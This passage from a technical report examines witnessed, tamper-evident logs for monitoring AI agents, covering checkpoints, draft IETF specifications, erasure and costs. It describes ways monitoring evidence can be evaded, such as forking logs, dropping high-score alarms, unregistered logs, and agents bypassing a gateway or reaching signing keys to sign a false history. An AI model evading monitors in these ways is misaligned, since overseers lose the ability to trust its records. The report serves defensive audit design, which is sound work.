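The more serious limitation is that the operator runs the outside log, and the experiment assumes the operator is honest. An operator who wanted to deceive an auditor could rewrite both records to match. As a safeguard, Dai and colleagues fetched the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched. But in a later test of two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

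A provider's copy is good evidence about a company that rents its model from someone else. But a frontier AI developer that runs agents on its own model is also the provider, so it would hold all three records.

### Matching entries from two writers

Two independent records are useful only if an auditor can match their entries. This is fairly easy for emails, because each message should appear once in each record, but harder for databases. *Disclosure Evidence* (Dogru, 2026), a draft specification, proposes comparing the receipts that a gateway issues for an AI assistant's data requests with the database's own activity counters. Each item gets one of five results: matched, activity without a receipt, a receipt without activity, excluded by a stated rule, or undecided.

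Even a small difference between the gateway's clock and the database's can lead to a false accusation that the assistant bypassed the gateway. In one case, the clocks were three seconds apart. If the gateway's clock is behind, a receipt written just after an audit period starts can be dated just before it. The database then shows activity in that period with no receipt from the same period. Dogru's procedure marks such an item undecided and reports the time difference.

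The comparison can also miss many queries that bypass the gateway, because one receipt that names a table matches any number of queries on that table during the period. An agent could read the customer table once through the gateway and a thousand times around it, and the comparison would find nothing wrong.

The operator also declares how many database queries each request should cause and how far the clocks may differ. As Dogru points out, the result can't be stronger than those declarations. An auditor should therefore run sample requests to check whether the declared numbers are plausible.

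### Logs that nobody registered

A company can also omit events, such as the actions of its riskiest agents, by recording them in a separate log that it doesn't register with its witnesses. The witnesses would correctly cosign the registered log and have no record of the other.

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft specification for private logs with outside checkpoints, acknowledges that such a log does not establish that it is the producer's only log, or that the producer added every record to it. The "completeness" it promises means only that nothing is missing from the sequence of entries the producer committed to.

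Strictly speaking, this isn't a fork, because the two logs have different names. If the company shows one log to auditor A and the other to auditor B, the auditors can find out by comparing names or checking an agreed register of log identities.

A register cannot reveal a log that the company keeps entirely to itself. Such a log does harm because its events are missing from the registered one, and an outside count can reveal that they are missing. If a gateway counts a million tool calls in a day and the registered log contains 800,000, the auditor knows that calls are missing without finding the second log.

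### Making the record a condition of acting

Comparing records reveals an omission only after the action has happened. Another approach is to block each action until a record of it exists.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that an agent must ask for permission before every tool call. The service writes its decision to a database before it answers. If it can't write the decision, it gives no permission, and in the strict setting the agent's software refuses the call.

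Over 70 runs, Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected different parts of the system. Among 155,946 requests, every decision that reached the agent's side had exactly one record. Shaw then changed a database setting so that the database confirmed each record before saving it to disk. In five runs with a database crash, the system lost the records of seven decisions it had already delivered, but every hash chain still verified.

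The record lists permissions, but a recorded permission does not prove that the agent acted on it. In the main test, for example, 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's software would have stopped waiting. On a laptop, the service typically handled 58.5 decisions a second for one customer organisation. A company whose agents make a million tool calls a day would need about 12 a second on average, and more at busy times.

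Shaw assumes that the operator is honest and that every call goes through the service, so this protects against crashes but not against a company that wants to leave something out of the log. An auditor should also ask which setting is in use, because by default the software lets a call run when the service doesn't respond and leaves a marker recording that it did.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that relies on outside services to enforce recording. A separate signer, tied to the machine's hardware, signs every request that needs a credential and writes a record each time it signs or refuses. Each signed request includes the latest hash of the signer's records, so every service the agent contacts receives something like a checkpoint. A regular signed message shows that the signer is still running. An administrator can stop the signer, but this leaves a visible gap.

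Editing a local file needs no credential, so the signer relies on the harness to report such actions and labels those records as harness-reported. The company could presumably also give the agent a second credential that bypasses the signer, so the design depends on outside services refusing anything the signer hasn't signed.

Special hardware can also help an auditor check the recorder. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that a trusted execution environment can attest that specific code is running inside it. An auditor who has read that code could confirm that it doesn't drop alarms with high scores, the trick described at the start of this section. The auditor would still have to trust the chip's maker and would not know whether every action reached the recorder. Zhang's PunkGo, for example, records what agents submit to it but does not confine them.

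*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that combines several of these ideas. It places recorders with keys in protected hardware at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if entry 43 follows entry 41, the auditor knows that entry 42 is missing.

The numbering does not help with an event that bypasses the recorders, or with a dishonest recorder that skips an event without using up a number. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can defeat a colluding recorder within a single organisation's control. They hope that its records will conflict with another organisation's.

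### Why auditors should still want witnesses

Witnesses are useful even if a company can leave an event out of the log, because they limit when the company can make that choice.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in March and a customer complains about the incident in June. Without outside checkpoints, the company can wait for the complaint, find the one alarm that matters among thousands, and delete it. If witnesses cosign a checkpoint every hour, the company has about an hour to decide whether to leave an alarm out of the log. It has to guess which alarms will matter later, or leave them all out, and a regulator would probably question why a busy monitor never raises an alarm.

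A program that drops every score above 0.9 before writing the log would avoid the guesswork. Witnesses can't detect or prevent the omission, but a second writer or attested code might.

If a company can't fork its log, any false history it gives must be the same for everyone. In the two-auditor example, leaving the alarm out of the log would satisfy the customer but not the regulator.

Witnesses also make a second record more informative. In the email case, without a witness, the auditor cannot tell whether the company never logged the fourth email or deleted it later. If a witness cosigned a checkpoint soon after the email went out, and today's log extends that checkpoint, any entry logged before the checkpoint would still be there. The auditor can then rule out that the company logged the email promptly and deleted it later. The company also cannot insert the missing entry now and say that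 it was there all along.

The gateway's log needs witnesses for the same reasons. If the company runs the gateway, it can fork that log or delete the fourth email from it. Once witnesses cosign both logs, hiding the email requires keeping it out of both before their next checkpoints.

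## Draft specifications: what a self-held log must give its witnesses and auditors

The closest published design to a self-held monitoring log with witnesses is the Checkpointed Local Log, which Mih submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in August 2026. A company using this design keeps every entry on its own machines and shares only signed checkpoints. The draft is one person's proposal and expires in March 2027. It covers most of what a company would have to promise its witnesses, and other drafts fill some of the gaps.

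### The Checkpointed Local Log

Mih keeps the log entries with the company to protect privacy and because a company that produces thousands a day won't accept the cost and delay of registering each one with an outside service.

An entry is usually the hash of a signed record that the company stores elsewhere. The company should add the entry as soon as the record exists. If it assembled the log at the end of the month instead, it could leave records out, and no later check would reveal the omissions.

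The log uses a Merkle Mountain Range, a variant of the Merkle tree. Seven entries form three complete trees, with four, two and one entries. An eighth entry would join them into a single tree of eight without changing any existing hash. Proofs are about as short as in an ordinary Merkle tree.

A checkpoint for the seven-entry log from the two-auditor example would contain the following:

| Field | Meaning | Example |
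|---|---|---|
| Log size | Number of entries | 7 |
| Commitment | Hashes that fix those entries, as a root does | Covers entries 1 to 7 |
| Previous size | Size at the previous checkpoint | 4 |
| Previous commitment | Copied from the previous checkpoint | Covers entries 1 to 4 |
| Time of issue | Set by the company | 15:00 |
| Cadence (optional) | Longest time until the next checkpoint | 3,600 seconds |

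The signed header also names the company and the log. These two names form the log identity, and witnesses compare only checkpoints with the same log identity.

Because each checkpoint names its predecessor, two checkpoints of different sizes can contradict each other even without a consistency proof. Suppose auditor A holds a checkpoint that goes from four entries to seven, and auditor B holds one that goes from four to nine. An honest log grows only once from its four-entry checkpoint, so the company has broken the rules. (A crash could also cause this, so the auditors would still have to investigate.)

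A company can use the format without publishing any checkpoints, but once it starts publishing them, it has to follow four rules.

The company must declare a cadence for its checkpoints, so that witnesses can tell when one is missing. The cadence also limits backdating, because the company can invent past entries only for the time since the last checkpoint, plus the time witnesses take to confirm the next one. But the draft sets no maximum interval between checkpoints, so a company could declare that it will publish only one a year.

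Each checkpoint must also extend the one before it. A witness that vouches for this must compare the previous size and commitment with those of the last checkpoint it accepted. If they differ, the witness must refuse to sign and treat the mismatch as evidence that the log has changed, "never as an error to be retried".

The company must name the outside witnesses it relies on. A witness that it runs itself counts only as a copy.

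Finally, the company must not present entries after the last witnessed checkpoint as stronger evidence than entries in a log without witnesses. If an auditor arrives at 15:50 and the last witnessed checkpoint is from 15:00, the auditor has only the company's word for the entries from the last 50 minutes.

Taken literally, the continuity rule can make an honest company look as if it tampered with its log. Suppose the company publishes checkpoints every hour and one witness is offline at 14:00. The 15:00 checkpoint names the 14:00 one as its predecessor, but the witness last accepted the 13:00 one, so it treats the mismatch as evidence of tampering. The company can avoid this by sending the missed checkpoint first, but then it has to track what each witness has accepted. C2SP's witness protocol handles outages better because the company can send a proof from whatever log size the witness last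 stored.

### Witnesses and timestamping services

A timestamping service signs a hash together with the current time and doesn't compare it with earlier hashes. If the company sent it branch A's seven-entry checkpoint at 15:00 and branch B's at 15:01, it would sign both. Each auditor would then have a valid outside signature on a different branch of the log. A witness that had accepted branch A, however, would refuse branch B.

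Timestamps still prevent the company from inventing either checkpoint later. Mih therefore accepts such a service as evidence of existence and time, but not of continuity. The draft has no field that shows whether the signer checked continuity, so the witness list should show auditors which kind of service each witness is.

The draft defines a mark for signatures from test programs. Software that recognises the mark must give the signature no weight, and software that follows the standard but doesn't recognise the mark will reject the signature as invalid. If someone forgets to turn off a test setting, the resulting signatures therefore won't be accepted as those of a real witness.

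### What SCITT and the agent drafts require

Several drafts for AI agents build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes outside "transparency services" that log signed statements, mainly about software. An organisation that registers a statement gets a receipt proving that the statement is in the service's log. The IETF published the architecture as a standards-track document in June 2026, so it has much more official backing than the individual drafts.

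A transparency service must check who issued a statement and whether the signature is valid. The service's operator decides on any further checks. IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), a draft that defines how software communicates with these services, also does not specify what those further checks should cover.

A company could therefore register checkpoints for both branches with the same service and get two valid receipts. An auditor who lists everything registered under the log's name would find both checkpoints, but one who checks only one receipt would miss the fork. The blockchain anchors in the Agent Flight Recorder require a similar search. The auditor also has to trust the service not to fork its own log. Birkholz and colleagues forbid such forks but leave each service to prevent them.

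The draft specifications also allow a service to roll back its log to a point before its signing key was stolen and issue new receipts with a new key. This could remove genuine checkpoints that a company registered after the theft, so auditors should keep their own copies.

In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) apply SCITT to records from users, agents and the tools that agents call. To protect against a compromised transparency service, they recommend registering records with several services and checking that the services agree. They acknowledge that this fails if the operators in all roles collude.

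*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has an independent custodian hold the records. Before admitting a record, the custodian checks its hash link, its time order and whether the sequence has gaps. These checks give auditors continuity one record at a time, but the log is no longer self-held, and a dishonest custodian could keep two chains.

IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026) has the strictest rules on continuity. It is an individual draft based on a registry that keeps logs for more than 600 AI agents. The registry signs a checkpoint every five minutes, and a witness must verify a consistency proof from the last checkpoint it saw before signing the new one. A witness's first signature for a log doesn't count as witnessing. Otherwise, someone could rewrite a log, then rename it or wipe the witness's storage to get a fresh signature on the false history.

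The developers added this rule after independent reviewers found the flaw in their software. They later found another flaw themselves, which let an attacker forge proofs with little effort for logs with more than about 4.3 billion entries. A company logging two million records a day would take almost six years to reach that size, but a dishonest one could sign a checkpoint with a false size.

In the Agent Record, the text that a witness signs doesn't include the time, so an auditor can't tell from the signature how old a checkpoint is. The draft also requires only one trusted witness for its highest verdict, so two auditors who trust different witnesses could accept different branches of the log.

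Other designs rely on signatures, timestamps or published hashes. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) describes a register of a company's AI systems and of incidents involving them. The company publishes the register's latest hash at least daily, with an outside timestamp and a copy in an independent archive. Sharif's revised format for agent logs (August 2026) adds optional timestamps from an outside service.

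*PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026) covers robots and closed sites that can't contact a witness at all. Its verifier states plainly when no outside evidence exists.

The word "witness" can also be misleading. *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026) uses "witness root" for a hash that the agent's own software calculates from the files of one agent run. Registering the hash with an outside service is optional. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packs a session's log into a signed archive with a script for checking it. An auditor should use an independent checker, since the company under audit could have altered the script.

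*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source recorder whose outside witness stores the number of records and the latest hash. The recorder uses a plain hash chain, so the witness cannot check that one hash extends another without receiving every hash in between. An auditor with the full file can check this later.

| Design | What outsiders receive | Must an outsider check continuity? |
|---|---|---|
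| Mih: Checkpointed Local Log | Checkpoints | Yes, if it vouches for continuity |
| IETF: Agent Record | Checkpoints and proofs | Yes, and a first signature doesn't count |
| Emirdag: SCITT profile | Records of important actions | Yes, but there is only one custodian |
| Birkholz and colleagues: SCITT | Signed statements, or hashes of their content | No, each service sets its own rules |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz: agent auditing | Records, or their hashes | No, but several services can be compared |
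| Reilly: governance register | The latest hash, at least daily | No |
| Sharif: Agent Audit Trail | Hashes, if the company wants timestamps | No |
| Sparysh and Verteletskyi: PALA-1 | The latest hash, if a witness is reachable | No |
| G: COGITATOR | One hash per run, if registered | No |

### Requirements for a monitoring log

A regulator could combine the best of these rules into a standard for AI monitoring logs. It would need at least seven requirements:

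1. **Each log has one registered identity.** Otherwise the company could show each auditor a log with a different name, and honest witnesses would sign both. A regulator should keep the register, listing each log's name, public key and the AI systems it covers. Auditors should take the key from there, because a key supplied with the log proves only that the log agrees with itself.

2. **All auditors use the same witness list and quorum.** Mih lets each auditor consult any subset of the witnesses, which can allow a fork even if every witness is honest.

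3. **The company adds a random salt to each field before hashing it.** Without salts, anyone who sees the hash of a short entry can try every likely value until one matches.

4. **The monitored AI system cannot reach the signing keys.** If it could, it might sign a false history itself. Sharif's revised draft recommends that, at higher trust levels, a separate component such as a gateway write the records and sign them with its own key. The company should also tell auditors which people and systems can use each key.

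5. **Keys change on a schedule, and the log records each change.** Emirdag sets a maximum of 12 months. In Mih's draft, the old key signs an entry that names the new one, and the log keeps its identity, so a new key doesn't give the company a fresh start. A thief with the old key could announce a false replacement, so the company should also confirm the change with the regulator. When a witness changes its key, the IETF draft on agent records recommends that both the old and new keys sign the change.

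6. **Witnesses raise an alarm when a checkpoint is late.** Notes from Sigsum (2021) warn that basic witnessing helps show that a log is append-only, but not that an auditor's view is fresh. A declared cadence makes a delay noticeable, but someone still has to report it. Each witness should notify the regulator and the auditors after a short grace period.

7. **Witnesses keep every old checkpoint.** Mih recommends this so that a thief with the company's key can't rewrite history. It also lets auditors find the entries for a particular hour. Witnesses should keep rejected checkpoints too, with a signed note of the reason. An unsigned refusal would be easy to forge against an honest company.

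Entries need salts because auditors, unlike witnesses, receive more than checkpoints, and an inclusion proof for one entry can reveal the contents of another. In the seven-entry log, an inclusion proof for entry 5 contains h6, the hash of the entry with the monitor's score. A score between 0.00 and 1.00 with two decimals has only 101 possible values. If entry 6 has no salt and the rest of it is predictable, an auditor with permission to see only entry 5 can find the score by hashing all 101 versions and comparing them with h6.

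Sharif's format hashes inputs and outputs without a salt, so anyone who can guess the content can check the guess against the hash. The draft is therefore wrong to say that nobody can recover the content from its hash.

Reilly hashes each field's name and value together with a new random salt of at least 128 bits. Someone who doesn't know the salt would have to try about 3.4 × 10^38 possible salts to test a guess at the value. To reveal a field, the company gives the auditor the value and its salt, and the auditor recalculates the hash. Because the hash includes the field's name, the company can't pass off one field's value as another's.

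### An on-demand audit

Suppose auditor B wants to know what a company's agents did between 14:00 and 15:00 on 3 March. The company logs two million records a day and publishes a checkpoint every hour. It has five witnesses, and auditors require four cosignatures.

1. B takes the log's name, public key and witness list from the regulator's register.
2. B asks the witnesses for the latest checkpoint that at least four of them have signed, and checks the signatures and their times. The company therefore can't give B an old checkpoint, and it has committed to the entries before it knows which ones B will request.
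3. B gets the 14:00 and 15:00 checkpoints for 3 March from the witnesses. Suppose their sizes are 120,000,000 and 120,083,333. B requests every entry from number 120,000,001 to number 120,083,333.
4. The company sends the field hashes for all these entries and reveals two fields in each: the type of event and any monitor score. It also sends a proof for the whole range.
5. B recalculates the root and compares it with the latest checkpoint. If even one entry is missing or different, the roots won't match.
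6. B asks the company to reveal more fields in the entries with high scores and in a random sample of the others.
7. B stores the checkpoints and reports the results, including anything the company failed to provide.

The proof for a range within one log is short because B can calculate most of the hashes from the entries. The company only has to add the hashes at the range's two edges, which number fewer than 60 for a log of 364 million entries. The field hashes take more space, about 27 megabytes for the hour with ten fields per entry.

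Revealing the type and score first keeps the work manageable. Zorz calculates that it would take twelve days, at one action a minute, to read the roughly 17,600 actions in an AI agent's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The hour in this example has nearly five times as many records.

B should request a continuous range of the log rather than "all alarms in March", so that it can verify that nothing committed to the log within that range is missing. If B asked only for alarms, the company could leave one out and still provide a valid inclusion proof for each of the others. Even in a complete range, the company might have labelled an alarm as a routine event when it wrote the entry, so B also needs the random sample. Some events may have reached the log late, so B might request the following hour as well.

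If the company refuses to provide entry 120,045,112, it cannot claim that the entry doesn't exist, because it has signed a checkpoint for a larger log. B should report the entry number, the date of the request and the reason the company gave. A failed disk or a legal duty to erase data may be a good reason, but the evidence is still missing. B shouldn't accept a different entry as a substitute.

The report also needs more than a single pass or fail. Sparysh and Verteletskyi have the verifier report separately whether the records agree with each other, whether any are missing, and whether they existed at the stated time. If the verifier has no outside record to check completeness against, it must report completeness as "not checked". B could report, for example, that the range is complete except for one entry, that the witnesses saw its checkpoint at 15:00, and that nobody has independently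 checked the monitor's scores.

### When the law requires erasure

Data protection law may require a company to erase personal data, such as a customer's name in a prompt, from its log. Under the drafts, the company destroys the content but keeps a hash of it.

Replacing a record with one of Sharif's tombstones breaks the next record's link, so the tombstone also stores the original record's hash. If the original contained a fingerprint of its full content, the draft recommends keeping that too. But the fingerprint is unsalted, so anyone who guesses the erased content can confirm the guess.

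Reilly's method is safer. The company destroys the value and its salt in every copy, including backups, and adds an entry recording which field it erased, when and on what legal basis. The entry must not identify the person who asked for the erasure. The salted hash remains, so all proofs still work. Reilly warns that short values can still be guessed after erasure, but with a random 128-bit salt, guessing them should be possible only if someone has kept the salt.

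An auditor who has already received the value may keep it, and only a contract can prevent that. Reilly knows of no jurisdiction that has settled whether destroying the value and salt satisfies a legal duty to erase. The draft therefore recommends keeping personal data out of the register where possible. This isn't always possible for a monitoring log, because a prompt containing personal data may be the main evidence of what an agent was supposed to do.

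Sparysh and Verteletskyi encrypt the content and put a hash of the encrypted version in the log. Destroying the key makes the content unreadable, but an auditor can still verify the chain. The company has to decide how much data each key protects. If it uses one key per day, erasing one person's prompt also erases everyone else's content from that day. A separate key for each session or person would avoid this.

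A dishonest company might use erasure as an excuse to hide an alarm. To make this harder, it should have to store the monitor's score, the time and the outcome of the review in separate fields without personal data, so that erasing the prompt leaves the alarm visible. Cosigned checkpoints also narrow down when the company added each erasure record, so an auditor can see whether a wave of erasures began just after an audit request.

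### What size and timing reveal

According to Mih, a checkpoint reveals only the log's size and cadence, but a series of sizes can still be informative. A sudden drop in new entries might indicate an outage, and a steady rise might indicate that a new product is selling well.

Frequent small registrations reveal more than hourly checkpoints. Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that registering a record shows that an interaction took place at a certain time, even if the service receives only a hash. An hourly checkpoint reveals only a total for the hour.

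An unscheduled checkpoint can also leak information. Reilly requires the company to publish a new hash immediately after recording an incident or suspending a system, so anyone watching could guess that something had gone wrong. The same draft advises companies worried about such leaks to add entries in batches on a fixed schedule. A monitoring log should keep its checkpoints on schedule and report urgent incidents to the regulator privately.

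The company can hide its activity further by adding dummy entries, which Mih allows without specifying a method. In the example, it could pad every hour to 100,000 entries, about 17% of them dummies. Outsiders would then see the same growth every hour unless real activity exceeded that number. Auditors must be able to open the dummies, or the company could hide real alarms among them.

### Who could serve as a witness

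A witness doesn't need to understand AI. Running the software may be easier than finding organisations that will refuse a conflicting checkpoint even when refusing is inconvenient.

Regulators are obvious candidates for witnesses because they can require checkpoints by law and investigate late ones. But a government that wants to protect a national AI company, or to hide its own use of the company's agents, could pressure its regulator to sign two conflicting histories. A regulator may also be slow to repair a server or replace staff.

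AI safety institutes have the technical skills and a strong interest in reliable evidence. Some need AI companies' cooperation to test models, which might make them reluctant to report a problem. An institute and a regulator under the same government could also give in to the same pressure, so auditors shouldn't count them as fully independent of each other.

Rival AI companies are good at running reliable servers and have a motive to expose a competitor's fork. But a rival might also refuse valid checkpoints to disrupt a competitor's audits, or use the log's size to track that competitor's business. Two companies that witness each other's logs might also agree to overlook each other's forks.

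Universities have less commercial interest in the result, though some receive funding or computing power from AI companies. Their witnesses may be less reliable, because a server run by one research group can fail after a grant ends or its maintainer leaves.

Commercial services could offer better uptime. Zorz reports that Brian Kuan, the developer of Halo-record, plans to fund it with a hosted witness service. But if the company under audit pays for the service, the witness risks losing a customer whenever it refuses to sign. Emirdag requires a custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. A fund that collects fees from all AI companies and pays the witnesses could help meet this requirement.

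A mixed group is safer than any one kind of witness. For example, auditors could require five signatures from a group of seven:

- one regulator
- a safety institute from another country
- two universities without a shared major funder
- a rival AI company
- an insurer that would have to pay for an agent's mistakes
- a commercial witness service.

This group could tolerate two dishonest witnesses, but only if its members are independent. They should use different software and hosting providers, and none should run its witness on a cloud service owned by the company under audit. That company might be able to copy the witness's key or restore its storage to an earlier state, and then get signatures on both branches without the member knowing.

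## Measurements and estimates: what witnessing costs

For a log of a billion entries with seven witnesses and a checkpoint every minute, the company and its witnesses exchange between 17 and 80 megabytes a day. This is an estimate calculated from the message format, because none of the experiments on agent logs measured the traffic. The sections below also use some measurements, mainly of blockchain transactions and of servers that run public certificate logs. There is very little evidence on staff time, so those figures are assumptions.

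### Bytes sent to the witnesses

The company that logs two million records a day would reach a billion entries after 500 days. One checkpoint a minute is 1,440 a day, and sending each to seven witnesses takes 10,080 submissions a day.

*Transparency Log Witness Protocol* defines the messages precisely enough to count their bytes. The protocol sends each 32-byte hash as a line of text, which takes 45 bytes with the line break, so a consistency proof of 30 hashes takes 1,350 bytes. Converting signatures to text makes them a third longer, and each signature line also includes the signer's name and a short key identifier.

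The choice of signature matters more than the proof. Ed25519, the compact kind common today, takes 64 bytes, while the quantum-resistant ML-DSA-44, which the protocol recommends for cosignatures, takes 2,420. With names as long as those in the protocol's own examples, one submission and its reply add up as follows:

| Part | Bytes with Ed25519 | Bytes with ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Old size and proof | 1,366 | 1,366 |
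| Text of the checkpoint | 85 | 85 |
| Company's signature | 125 | 3,265 |
| Witness's cosignature | 128 | 3,268 |
| Total | 1,704 | 7,984 |

If the company signs with Ed25519 and only the witnesses use ML-DSA-44, the total is 4,844 bytes, or 49 megabytes a day for all seven witnesses.

These totals exclude the overhead of the web connection, which the protocol limits by recommending that both sides keep connections open. But 30 hashes is close to the maximum for a billion entries. Two checkpoints a minute apart share most of their tree, so a typical proof would need somewhat more than 20 hashes.

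Traffic rises and falls in proportion to the number of checkpoints:

| Cadence | Submissions a day | Daily traffic, Ed25519 | Daily traffic, ML-DSA-44 | One witness's archive after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 604,800 | 1.0 GB | 4.8 GB | 11 to 209 GB |
| One minute | 10,080 | 17 MB | 80 MB | 0.18 to 3.5 GB |
| One hour | 168 | 0.3 MB | 1.3 MB | 3 to 58 MB |

The last column is for a witness that keeps every checkpoint with both signatures, which a standard for monitoring logs should require. The protocol requires a witness to keep only the latest checkpoint for each log, which takes 210 bytes to 3.4 kilobytes.

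The larger signatures would also mean bigger checkpoints for auditors. A checkpoint with five cosignatures is under a kilobyte with Ed25519 and about 20 kilobytes with ML-DSA-44, which is still small enough to email.

### One witness with thousands of logs

A witness that serves the whole industry has to handle the combined requests from every log. Google runs a test witness that loads a shared list with "10qps-4klogs" in its name, which presumably means ten requests a second from up to 4,000 logs. That rate would be enough for 600 logs that each send a checkpoint every minute, but only ten that each send one every second. If the list were full, each of the 4,000 logs could send a checkpoint about every seven minutes.

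Software logs need fewer checkpoints because they are often idle. Valsorda set the key directory to publish a checkpoint within about a second of a change, but only once a day if nothing changes, to reduce the witnesses' work. A busy company's monitoring log would have new entries every minute, and even an idle one would still have to publish checkpoints on schedule.

A witness that archived every checkpoint would store about 2 terabytes a year at ten requests a second with ML-DSA-44 signatures. That is modest for a server, but keeping only the latest checkpoint from each of 4,000 logs would take 13 megabytes. A witness could store less by archiving one checkpoint an hour, but auditors would then have fewer old checkpoints to compare.

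### What anchoring costs

The Agent Flight Recorder study used Ethereum, a blockchain that charges for computation in units called gas. The price of a unit varies with demand and is usually quoted in gwei, or billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency.

Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to a test network and measured an average of 91,800 gas each. They paid no real fees, so they estimated dollar costs by assuming an ether price of $2,500 and a gas price of 30 gwei on Ethereum itself, or 0.01 gwei on a secondary network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. They call the results illustrative.

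The assumption for Ethereum is now far too high. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026) puts the daily average for April near 0.5 gwei and describes the habit of planning for 10 to 30 gwei as outdated. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* (2026) found a median of 0.062 gwei on 26 November, when an ether cost $1,692. Applying each price to the measured 91,800 gas gives these costs:

| Prices used | One anchor | One anchor a minute, per day |
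|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, as the study assumed | $6.89 | $9,914 |
| Ethereum, April 2026 | $0.11 | $155 |
| Ethereum, 26 November 2026 | $0.0096 | $14 |
| Secondary network, as the study assumed | $0.0023 | $3.30 |

The study found Ethereum 3,000 times as expensive as the secondary network. At November's fees, anchoring on Ethereum costs only about four times what the study projected for the secondary network, though that network's fees may also have changed.

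But a company could not count on paying only $14 a day. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Mainnet Revenue Falls 88% Over Four Weeks to About $1.51 Million* (2026), the network's weekly revenue fell by 88% in the four weeks to 30 November. If the price of gas fell in proportion, the same anchors would have cost about $115 a day at the start of the month.

Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will also change how much gas an anchor uses. An anchor consists mostly of new data that the blockchain must store permanently. The blockchain explorer Ethernal gives the current charge for new storage as roughly 313 gas per byte. Reth's *Module eip8037*, part of the documentation for a program that runs Ethereum, gives the charge after the upgrade as 1,530 gas per byte.

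CoinLab lists 22,100 gas for writing one new storage slot, so the measured total would fit a contract that fills three slots. In that case, an anchor would use three to four times as much gas after the upgrade, and the cost at November's prices would rise to about $50 a day. The upgrade should also let Ethereum process more transactions, which may push the price of gas down again.

A company that anchors its log on Ethereum would have to prepare for the repricing. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) warns that some contracts may stop working without an update, although a higher gas limit fixes most of the problems it found. If the company's software kept the old limit, its anchors might fail, leaving a gap that would look to an auditor like a deliberate delay.

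The daily cost depends on the number of anchors, not the number of entries. The study's figure of $2.30 per 100,000 events applies to batches of 100. At that batch size, the company with two million records a day would pay $46 a day on the secondary network, or about $193 on Ethereum at November's fees. If it anchored once a minute instead, each anchor would cover about 1,400 records.

### How long cosignatures take

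Witnessing also adds delay. Developers of Sigsum and Sigstore discussed how much in the 2024 email thread *Witnessing for high-traffic log*. Sigsum planned to accept a delay of five to ten seconds. In each round, the log would pick its current checkpoint, collect as many cosignatures as it could, publish the result and begin again.

People on the Sigstore side wanted to stay closer to one second, because existing software might time out before a ten-second reply arrived. A log can go faster by starting the next round as soon as it has the minimum number of cosignatures, but it then has to keep track of each witness separately. For example, if a reply gets lost, the witness may have stored the new checkpoint even though the log never received the signature. The log's next request to that witness will then give the wrong old size, and the log will have to ask again.

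Sigstore eventually accepted a longer wait. Its *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the new version of the log takes a few seconds to answer because it batches requests, which allows heavier traffic and witnessing. Cosigning took less than a second in Valsorda's key directory, which contacts all its witnesses at once. These figures come from working software but are not systematic measurements, and neither system required five cosignatures from seven organisations.

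For a monitoring log, the important quantity is how long the company can still fork its latest entries, which is at most the cadence plus the witnesses' delay:

| Cadence | Witness delay | Longest time open to forking | Records written in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 1 second | 2 seconds | 46 |
| One minute | 1 second | 61 seconds | 1,400 |
| One minute | 10 seconds | 70 seconds | 1,600 |
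| One hour | 10 seconds | 60 minutes and 10 seconds | 84,000 |

If a company publishes a checkpoint every minute, a witnessing round that takes ten seconds instead of one makes the exposed period only 15% longer, and with hourly checkpoints the difference almost disappears. The delay that worried Sigstore would matter only to a company that wanted to protect its entries within seconds. Sigsum's plan requires one round to finish before the next begins, so a ten-second round could leave an entry exposed for up to 20 seconds, however often the company wanted to publish.

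People who sign software have to wait for cosignatures because they need to publish the finished proof with their release. An AI agent doesn't need the proof to continue, so the company can add each event to its log within a millisecond or so and collect the cosignatures afterwards. If an agent had to wait ten seconds after each of a thousand tool calls, the job would take almost three hours longer. Waiting may still make sense before a few irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer's database.

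### What operators pay for servers

Published costs exist for certificate logs, which do far more work than witnesses. Valsorda's *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* puts the cost of Tuscolo, a log that Geomys helps run, at $10,000 a year. That includes hardware, data centre space and bandwidth, but apparently not staff.

The machine is larger than it needs to be. In April 2026, *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (Valsorda, 2026) reported that the software was using two processor cores, 300 megabytes of memory, 260 gibibytes of disk space and about 250 megabits per second. By June, disk use had risen to 314 gibibytes and traffic to between 400 and 800 megabits per second.

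Even the April rate is 2.7 terabytes a day. With the larger signatures, the seven witnesses in the example would together handle about 1/33,000 of that. If Tuscolo's whole cost depended on traffic, their share would be 30 cents a year.

Older certificate logs were much more expensive. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* quotes Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, as describing its yearly costs as "approaching seven figures". MerkleMap argues that cloud databases for the same work should cost no more than $100,000 to $200,000, but it opposes the newer kind of log and so has an interest in the dispute. benjojo, who runs Tuscolo with Valsorda, expected Tuscolo to cost about a fiftieth as much as established logs. Multiplying $10,000 by 50 gives $500,000, which is closer to Let's Encrypt's figure.

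The savings come mostly from a simpler design. Older logs use large groups of database servers, while newer ones store ordinary files that any web server can deliver. Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) describes three newer logs that each needed only one server to take in new certificates, even though Let's Encrypt issues most of the world's publicly trusted certificates. An AI company could use the same design for its own log, with access controls on the files.

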